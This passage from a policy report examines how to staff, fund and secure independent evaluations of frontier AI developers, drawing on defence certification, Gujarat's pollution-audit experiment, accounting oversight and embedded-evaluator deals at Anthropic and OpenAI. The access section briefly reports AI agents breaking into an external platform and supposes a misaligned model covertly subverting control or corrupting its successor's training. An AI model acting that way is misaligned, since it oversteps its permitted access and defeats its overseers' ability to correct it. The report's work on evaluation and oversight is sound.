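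ISI says contractors weren't ready, so assessors filled their time with advice and mock assessments. ISI sells help with preparation and has an interest in saying this, but the EU's experience with medical devices supports the explanation. Contractors also had no general duty to hire an assessor yet. A regulator can therefore have idle evaluators even as a shortage approaches, if companies put off preparing until just before the deadline.

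The department suspended the November phase on 13 July 2026 and began a 60-day review, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). On 3 September it told contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from solicitations and existing contracts. By late October its task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

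The department said it paused Phase 2 because of cost and paperwork, so CMMC is not a clear example of a mandate that failed for lack of evaluators. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports the Small Business Administration estimates that the department relied on: $593,800 per certification for a small business that needed an outside assessment, and about $388,600 for one that could assess itself. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about two-thirds of the cost of an externally assessed certification came from meeting the standard and documenting it. More assessors might have lowered assessment fees but would have done little to reduce those other costs.

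The largest AI developers can afford such sums. Smaller ones may not be able to, and their complaints could defeat a mandate even if the companies it mainly concerns can afford it. A budget for a mandate should therefore include developers' staff time as well as evaluators' fees.

### What extra inspections achieved in Gujarat

Even a regulator that gets all the staff it needs may be disappointed by what they achieve. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested this. The state's pollution board had strict limits to enforce but too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the rules required. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes how researchers working with the board randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive more inspections, while the other 479 continued as before. This experiment was separate from one in the same state that changed how environmental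 auditors were chosen and paid.

The researchers provided the resources to bring inspections of the first group up to the official minimum. Each plant was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, about three visits a year on average. The board's own teams of one engineer and one scientist carried out the inspections. The extra visits were assigned at random, so officials could not choose which plants received them. The plants received more than twice as many inspections as the comparison group.

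In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that the plants' compliance with the emission standards rose only a little. They attribute this to poor targeting of the random visits. When officials chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they suspected most. Some of these plants could expect ten visits a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. The random visits found few extreme violators, and the board kept its costly penalties, such as closing a plant, mainly for those violators.

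Duflo and colleagues modeled how the board chose which plants to inspect and fitted the model to the experimental data, to separate the effect of the number of inspections from the effect of targeting. In the model, inspections that officials assigned reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the experiment directly measured the small effect of doubling inspections.

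The comparison with AI is loose, because a regulator with ten frontier developers can visit them all, and pollution from a chimney is easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive. But the regulator still has to choose which systems and dangers to examine most closely. A mandate that prescribes the same 600 person-days for everyone uses evaluators much as the experiment used the extra inspectors. The legislature could instead require 400 for each evaluation, which in the invented example would leave 4,000 person-days a year for following up whatever looks worst. The value of that reserve would depend on the regulator's information, and the Gujarat board had poor information about which plants polluted most.

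### Will demand create the supply?

Supporters of an early mandate reply that people won't train for a profession that has no customers. Fortune (2026) published this argument for the FRONTIER Act: most of the expertise is now inside the companies that build the models, but independent verification would become its own field and attract engineers, security researchers, auditors and eventually insurers.

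There is good evidence that mandates increase the supply of evaluators. CMMC, the US Defense Department's cybersecurity certification programme, had no authorised assessment firms in 2020 and about 100 by early 2026, before outside certification became a general requirement. The number of notified bodies for medical devices more than doubled after the EU's Medical Device Regulation began to apply. Voluntary demand seldom produces this much growth.

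The difficulty is getting enough evaluators in time. Suppose 40 suitable AI evaluators exist when a law passes, 100 are needed to carry it out, and the number grows by 50% a year. After eighteen months, roughly the notice that Illinois gave, there are about 73, and it takes more than two years to reach 100. This growth may also be less useful than it looks, because an evaluator hired from a developer's safety team leaves that team with one fewer person. The cooling-off periods that protect independence may also keep the new evaluator from examining the former employer at first.

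Brundage and colleagues warn that impossible demands encourage corner-cutting, and their warning applies to this gap. In the invented example, 40 evaluators supply 4,800 person-days for 20 evaluations, or 240 per evaluation instead of 600. All 20 reports can still appear on time, but evaluators will probably drop the slow parts, such as repeated attempts to draw out a dangerous ability or interviews with junior staff, and readers will have trouble noticing the omission.

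Whether a shortage of evaluators leads to queues or superficial work depends largely on how closely they are supervised. European authorities supervised notified bodies closely, so certificates came late and the legislature had to move the deadline. Where supervision is weak, evaluators can meet the deadline by doing less. Queues are at least visible, and politicians quickly hear about them from the companies that are waiting. A regulator short of staff should probably secure supervisors before evaluators.

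Demand also creates supply only if investors believe it will last. Assessment firms that had trained people for CMMC's November phase lost the legal requirement four months before it was due to start, but they kept some of their customers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, in which 78.2% of contractors said they were still working towards certification or already had it. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said the larger companies they supply had paused their own requirements. Private customers can keep assessors in business when the government pauses a requirement, but frontier AI developers have few customers who could insist on an audit.

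### Measuring capacity before the duty begins

A regulator can estimate how much evaluator time is available by asking every likely evaluator for a list of named staff, their skills, the developers they can't examine, and the days they could offer each quarter. It needs names to avoid double-counting specialists, since the same person may appear in several firms' plans. The regulator should also ask developers whether their records are ready, because waiting for documents uses up evaluators' time. It can then compare the time available with the hours its trial evaluations took, for each skill and quarter.

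If the supply falls short, the legislature can reduce the scope or frequency of evaluations, or phase in the duties. Suppose the survey finds 60 available evaluators, who have 7,200 person-days a year between them, and each evaluation needs 600. Evaluating ten developers twice a year would leave only 360 person-days for each evaluation. Evaluating them once a year would take 6,000 person-days, leaving 1,200 to investigate the most worrying results.

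## Making evaluators independent of those they evaluate

Giving evaluators more time achieves little if they leave out findings their clients would dislike. An evaluator is independent when its findings have no effect on its income, its next contract or its staff's careers. Few evaluators of frontier AI are independent in this sense, and most auditors in other industries are not either, because the companies they examine usually choose and pay them.

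### How findings become softer

Even when every evaluator is honest, a developer can soften an evaluation before hiring anyone, by seeking out the evaluator likely to be most favourable. Suppose three evaluators each have an even chance of concluding that a safeguard is inadequate, and they form their views independently. A developer that hires one at random has a 50% chance of getting a bad report. If it can sound out all three and hire the most favourable, it gets a bad report only when all three would have written one, which happens 12.5% of the time.

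The contract then sets the evaluation's scope, timing, access and publication rules. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have withheld model details and demanded very fast results. An evaluator that agrees to ignore how a developer uses a model internally can write an accurate report that misses the worst problem.

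Evaluators make hundreds of small decisions, such as whether a strange transcript is a failure or a fluke, and whether to call a weakness "serious" or "notable". Each choice may be defensible, but together they can bias the result. The developer then sees a draft and corrects its errors. It will naturally contest mistakes that make it look bad and may not mention those that flatter it, so even a fair correction procedure tends to make the report more favorable to the developer.

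Finally, an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to soften its reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that a client brings in $1 million of profit a year and would normally stay for five years. If a harsh report makes the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave at once, it costs the evaluator $2 million on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being discovered, the resulting damage to the evaluator's reputation must exceed $40 million to outweigh that loss. If rechecks raise the chance of discovery to 20%, the threshold falls to $10 million. The temptation to soften a report grows with the client's share of the evaluator's income.

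Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

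Each contract also makes the arrangement harder to change. The evaluator hires people because it expects renewals, starts selling advice to the same clients, and loses staff to them. Evaluators that do well under the present rules have a reason to defend them, and those that would do better under different rules may not exist yet. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

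After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and required a committee of directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. But companies still paid their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

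Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over what the evaluators may publish have already begun.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence that a different arrangement can change auditors' behaviour comes from Gujarat, the Indian state whose extra factory inspections achieved little. Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state's pollution board. The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

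These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors could profit only by skipping measurements. Auditors, plants and officials all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

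- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

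Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some of the plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare what auditors had reported with the actual pollution. For airborne particles, auditors under the old rules had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to satisfy the board but not so low as to look suspicious.

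| Second-year readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings in the same range, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, although some auditors evidently still misreported. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where they could not lose the client. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better auditors volunteering for the new system.

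Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting 0.21 standard deviations less, on average, than the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Accurate reports mainly put the dirtiest plants at risk, because the board reserved its costly penalties for extreme violators. It took its harshest actions in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

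Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they warn that the calculation uses several strong assumptions.

The experiment tested the four changes as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. Rechecks may have mattered too. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised their readings there could be rechecked. The researchers think the parts depend on one another, because higher pay without rechecks gives auditors no added reason to be accurate, and rechecks do little if a reputation for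 leniency still wins customers.

### Factory audits in supply chains

Large brands often send auditors to inspect working conditions at their suppliers' factories. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected labour standard a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory at different times and adjusted for factors such as the number of auditors and previous audits. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who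 had audited the factory before.

This evidence is weaker than the experiment's. Nobody assigned the payers at random, and Short and colleagues included the payer mainly as a control while studying other influences. The comparison is more believable because the auditing company told the researchers that a factory's record did not determine who paid. Nobody repeated the inspections, so the study shows how many violations auditors reported but not which audits were right.

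The effect of payment was much smaller than in Gujarat, perhaps because the brands kept more control. They nearly always decided which factories needed an audit and who would pay, and they seem to have usually chosen the auditing company too. A factory that pays for the audit but cannot choose the auditor has less power over the result. This would fit the view that choosing the evaluator matters more than paying it, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle the question.

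Auditors' training affected the number of violations reported at least as much as who paid for the audit. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. The difference between payers was 0.6 of a violation, and the difference between returning and new auditors was 0.3. A regulator that excludes its most skilled evaluators to avoid every possible conflict of interest may therefore end up with fewer violations reported.

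### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

Auditors in Gujarat responded to whoever could reward or dismiss them, and AI evaluators very likely do the same. The size of the effect in Gujarat can't be applied to AI, because many auditors there invented measurements, whereas the danger with AI evaluators is more often that they test too narrowly or describe their findings too mildly. Nobody has estimated how common these problems are.

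Random assignment needs a large pool of evaluators. Suppose six organisations can evaluate frontier models and three have conflicts with a particular developer. If a regulator draws one of the other three at random twice a year, each would evaluate that developer about once every eighteen months on average. Each would therefore still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, particularly if the developer also buys voluntary work from it. Learning how a developer operates also takes months, and Duflo and colleagues themselves suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors have that much to learn.

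Rechecking suits some evaluation tasks better than others. A second team can reread the same release records, or rerun a capability test on the same version of a model if the developer has kept it. In the earlier hypothetical example, rechecking a fifth of the 12,000 person-days of work would occupy 20 more evaluators.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is riskier because it requires a right answer to compare against. The Gujarat colleges used the same instruments as the auditors, but two honest experts can disagree about a model's total risk. An evaluator who earns a bonus for matching a second evaluator will try to guess that evaluator's answer and may leave out an unusual but correct warning. A regulator should limit accuracy pay to findings that another team can reproduce.

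### Who chooses and who pays

Choosing the evaluator and paying it are separate powers, and a legislature can give them to different bodies. It has four main options.

| Model | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | Developer | Developer | Rewards leniency |
| Pooled levy | Fund | All developers | The fund itself may favour its contributors |
| Regulator appoints | Regulator | Usually the developer | Depends on the regulator's skill and neutrality |
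| Public evaluator | Government | Usually taxpayers | Political pressure and low salaries |

When developers pay their evaluators, no new institution is needed and developers have a reason to keep costs down. Evaluators can also compete on quality, if customers and regulators can recognise it. A large evaluator with many clients has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation is a stronger safeguard in concentrated markets, but say recent American history suggests it is not enough without oversight. A frontier AI evaluator also cannot have many clients, because there are so few frontier developers.

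Under a pooled levy, a developer does not pay its own evaluator directly. Industry set up a similar arrangement after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, when more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection companies. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate that each leading company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. At the $2.3 million per evaluation estimated earlier, each contribution would pay for 4 to 21 evaluations.

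Under the plan, an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would rotate assessors between companies after a set period and give assessors a protected way to report interference. However, the Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by AI companies, would bring the members together and provide the initial funding. Because the fund would be voluntary, contributors could leave if they disliked the results, so its managers would have to please them much as an evaluator has to please a client. A compulsory levy would prevent contributors from leaving.

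Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the levy. A developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending, because the cloud company owns the data centres. A levy based on total spending on training and running models would be harder to avoid, though officials would need access to the developer's accounts to check the amount.

Having a regulator appoint evaluators provides much of the benefit of a fund without creating one. Kalkar and colleagues cite a British precedent in which the Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at that firm's expense. The regulator has to set a fee that covers the work, to avoid the problems that low prices caused in Gujarat's market. It must also limit the number of days, because an evaluator that the client cannot dismiss has little reason to finish early. The larger risk is that officials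 choose poor evaluators, or ones who will say what the government wants to hear.

That risk is even greater with a public evaluator, whose staff work for the government. A ministry may resist a critical report if it hopes to attract AI investment, or accept one too readily if it is in dispute with the developer. Public evaluators also find it hard to match private salaries. But they do not need to win the next contract, and they may have access to secret information about weapons that no private firm could see.

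Public funding doesn't guarantee an evaluator's independence if the developer controls everything else the evaluation requires. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) asks who controls the computing power, data, funding and access. In one international testing exercise, Kenya got access to the systems through the exercise itself, and there is no public record of how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. An evaluator in that position may be unable to test a model again, even if it is free to criticise it.

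Appointment by a regulator at the developer's expense looks like the best of the four options for the first years of a mandate. Because there are few developers, random assignment is less useful, but individual appointments are easy. With ten developers each evaluated twice a year, the regulator would make only twenty appointments annually. A government could still keep the most sensitive tests for its own institute, as Stein and colleagues recommend.

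### Checking the evaluators

Even after choosing evaluators well, a regulator needs to know how they behave. The best-known model for this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the auditors of public companies. It is a private non-profit under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints its members and approves its rules. Listed companies and brokers fund it through fees, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the auditors it inspects.

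Accounting firms must register with the board before they audit a listed company. The board inspects a selection of audits from the largest firms every year and from the others at least once every three years, and it can fine or bar firms. In 46% of the audits examined in 2023, inspectors found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. But it is high enough to show that two decades of inspections had not made audits reliable, even though they uncovered failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

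An oversight body can also be compromised itself, as the board was. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees whom KPMG had hired and from one who still worked at the board. KPMG staff then reviewed and altered some of the files for those audits. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. Rechecks do little good if auditors know where they will happen, which auditors in Gujarat did not, though they knew rechecks were possible.

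Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI auditors, one that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. No such board exists yet. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 calls for outside assessment, but Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does omit these points, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

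Evaluators have written a voluntary standard for themselves, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared standard is useful because a small evaluator that rejects bad terms alone loses the work, but a developer cannot easily go elsewhere if every good evaluator rejects the same terms. However, AEF-1 cannot bind evaluators who have not adopted it or force a developer to accept it.

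California has gone further with two laws signed in September 2026, though neither requires developers to have an audit. Under one of them, AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California from 2029 must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. A covered audit examines the controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

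AB 1405 prohibits an auditor from taking on an audit if any financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years. If the agency confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's Attorney General.

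SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. An IVO must report every year on its methods, its governance and any funding relevant to its independence. The agency will write the detailed criteria and the procedures for suspending an IVO. Developers have some reason to prefer IVOs, because a court may consider an IVO's audit if somebody sues over harm from a model.

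Miranda Bogen of CDT told CIO Dive that the framework was a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits. Its safeguards for independence are still closer to Gujarat's old rules than to the new ones. The client can choose and pay its auditor, and the agency investigates alleged violations but has no programme of surprise rechecks. The ten-year record would at least let a future oversight body examine old audits. The federal FRONTIER Act's proposed licensing would give officials more control over who qualifies, and they could order a repeat assessment, which could reveal whether a licensed verifier had softened a report.

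### Evaluators with ties to the developers

Strict independence rules shrink a pool of evaluators that is already small and drawn largely from the developers. Kalkar and colleagues note that many evaluators also know developers' staff socially and hold similar views about which AI risks matter. Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees may still own shares they cannot sell for years, and assessors may later take jobs at the companies they assessed.

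Past employment is the easiest of these problems to manage, because the rule can be narrow. Suppose there are 40 qualified evaluators, and 12 of them left developers in the past year, 4 from each of three companies. If a one-year rule bars people only from evaluating their former employer, 36 remain available for each company. If it bars them from evaluating any developer, only 28 remain. With a two-year rule and the same number of departures each year, 32 remain under the narrow rule and 16 under the broad one. Lengthening the rule therefore excludes few additional evaluators if it applies only to the former employer, but many if it covers the whole industry.

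Conflicts of interest from shares are harder to resolve. An evaluator who owns $2 million of shares in a developer loses $40,000 if a critical report lowers their value by 2%. The same evaluator has a conflict when evaluating a competitor, because a harsh report on a rival might raise the value of the shares. A blind trust, in which somebody else manages the investments, doesn't help if it cannot sell the shares, because the owner still knows what it holds. Evaluators should sell their shares if they can. Those who cannot should take no part in evaluating the company whose shares they own, and should work on evaluations of its competitors only after disclosing the shares and without deciding the findings.

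A team can still use the knowledge of people with conflicts of interest. A former employee can explain how a developer stores its records, help design a test or train colleagues, while someone else interprets the results and signs the report. Koivula and Tlaie recommend the four-eyes principle, under which at least two people must approve important decisions. It works best if the second person has no tie to the developer. A former employee who holds shares in the developer goes against their own interest by reporting a serious fault, so such a report is more credible than a clean one from the same person.

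Conflicts of interest over future jobs are the hardest to police. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between evaluators and AI companies. But a young engineer may refuse to become an evaluator if it means giving up jobs at the best-paying companies in the field. A one-year ban on joining a company the engineer has just evaluated, with some pay during the wait, would deter fewer people than a general ban. Anyone who starts negotiating for a job with a company they are evaluating should leave the evaluation at once.

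An evaluator can be independent of developers and still have other loyalties. One whose donors believe that AI is extremely dangerous may be under pressure to find danger, and one that hopes for government contracts may avoid embarrassing a minister. Kalkar and colleagues want an explicit requirement of neutrality, by which they mean that evaluators may hold opinions about AI but must not prefer a particular result. Disclosure rules should therefore cover donors and public funders as well as developers. A team with varied backgrounds also helps, since evaluators from the same few laboratories may overlook the same things.

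### What must exist on the first day

A safeguard has to exist from the first evaluation if later evaluations will make it harder to introduce, or if evidence will disappear without it. Other safeguards can wait until the regulator has experience and the market for evaluations has grown.

| Safeguard | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of payments, shares, donors and recent or planned jobs | First day | Costs little, and nobody can manage hidden conflicts |
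| No review of one's own work, and no sale of advice to the client | First day | Evaluators will defend this income once they have it |
| A fixed fee that does not depend on the findings | First day | Removes the most direct reward for leniency |
| Regulator chooses the evaluator, or can reject the developer's choice | First day | Developers will resist losing this power later |
| No dismissal or veto by the developer, and a full report to the regulator at the same time | First day | Protects the first unwelcome finding |
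| Preserved records and model versions | First day | Nobody can recheck what no longer exists |
| Surprise rechecks | Begin small in the first year | Need a second team for each task |
| Compulsory rotation | Later | Needs enough qualified evaluators |
| Accuracy pay | Later, for reproducible facts only | Needs a record of rechecks |
| Pooled fund and a separate oversight board | Later | Need staff and rules, but the legal power should be in the first law |

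*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators to keep them from becoming too familiar with the developer. The period for rotation should still be long enough for a team to learn how the developer works. A regulator could rotate the people who decide the findings every two or three years and let the technical staff stay longer. The paper also warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records can undermine their independence.

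Some legislatures will insist on letting developers choose their own evaluators. In that case, the regulator should at least be able to order a second evaluation by a different evaluator, at the developer's expense and without giving a reason. If evaluators believe the regulator might use this power, it may rarely need to.

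## Gaining developers' acceptance and access to their systems

An evaluator whom the developer can neither choose nor dismiss still has to get most of the evidence from that developer. Legislators therefore want to know whether the industry "accepts" a mandate, which can mean three things. A developer may agree that outsiders have a legitimate claim to examine it. It may cooperate in practice by opening its systems, producing records and letting staff talk to evaluators. Or it may consent to the particular rules. These can differ widely within one company. OpenAI, for example, supports compulsory federal audits, but it gives its current evaluators less access than its chief executive promised and has not endorsed all of the bill that would require the audits.

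A mandate requires developers' cooperation because nobody outside a frontier developer can find out what an unreleased model did last month unless the company shows them. A pollution inspector, by contrast, can measure a chimney's emissions directly. A legal duty with penalties can produce most of the necessary cooperation, even if it is grudging. It helps if developers also consider evaluation legitimate, because staff answer more fully when the questions seem reasonable and the company is less likely to challenge the law in court. But a regulator can manage if one or two developers never accept evaluation as legitimate.

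Legislators should not wait for developers to agree to the rules before mandating external evaluation. If each developer has a veto, the rules will be only as strict as the least willing developer will accept. Regulators should still consult developers, who know which records exist, how long a test would tie up their computers, and which questions would expose a trade secret.

A reluctant developer can usually obstruct an evaluation without refusing any request. It can answer slowly and too literally, or deliver thousands of unindexed pages the week before the deadline. The drafters of a mandate therefore have to define cooperation in some detail, which requires knowing what evaluators need to see.

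### What access involves

Most outsiders can use a model only as customers do, by sending it text and reading the reply. An evaluator learns more by reading the model's raw reasoning, testing a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, or retraining the model to see which abilities emerge.

Developers also save copies of a model throughout training, called checkpoints, and their staff may use a model long before its public release. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also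 do damage inside the company before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Apollo Research evaluates models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do this kind of work, but its argument applies whoever does it.

A developer's records and staff give evaluators information that they can't get from the model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Each of these sources can expose gaps in the others. A memo written before anyone expected a review is harder to slant than an answer to an evaluator, and an interview can bring out things that nobody wrote down.

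Evaluators often get too little access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so a developer and an evaluator can disagree about what access is appropriate and both claim to be following the code.

A confidential channel for employees to approach the evaluator may be more useful than a long interview list. Suppose, as an invented example, that 400 people work on a project and five of them know about a serious problem. If the evaluator interviews 20 people chosen at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the five is about 23%. With 100 interviews, it is 76%. If the company chooses the interviewees, it may be zero. Now suppose that any employee can approach the evaluator in confidence, and that each of the five has an even chance of doing so. The evaluator then has a 97%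 chance of hearing about the problem without scheduling any interviews. If employees believe that management will learn of the conversation, and each of the five is only 10% likely to come forward, that chance falls to 41%. A rule requiring the evaluator to tell the company about contacts could therefore destroy much of the channel's value.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. A competitor could save months by learning how a model was trained, and a criminal could use a description of a weak safeguard. Developers can protect their secrets by having evaluators work on site, on company computers, and checking anything they take away. They can also put certain subjects, systems or people off limits. Working on site is somewhat less convenient for evaluators, but off-limits restrictions may hide what the evaluation is meant to examine. A mandate should therefore use on-site controls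 wherever it can, and require a specific reason for anything that stays off limits.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, both companies began letting outside evaluators work in their offices for weeks or months at a time, an arrangement known as embedding. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The company wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let outsiders examine the material and report their reasoned conclusions.

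The six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Most evaluations probably don't need these architectural details, though they would matter if a new design hid more of a model's reasoning. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

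Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

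OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with its own task and terms. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with access close to that of company risk teams | Redaction in narrow, predefined categories |
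| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert human control | Six people for four months, with scoped access | Redaction of confidential information; company must confirm what staff said |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run; later, a test of monitoring | Checkpoints, test records and monitoring records for that run | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
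| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Redaction of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research has the most carefully balanced terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose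 the refusal in its report and explain how it limits the conclusions. The confirmation requirement keeps gossip out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that employees know but nobody has written down. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce published its conditions in similar detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full report. Transluce cannot publish results about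 internal-only models. This is the weakest term, because dangers that arise before release are the best reason for embedding assessors. The committee will learn about those dangers, but the public and the government may not.

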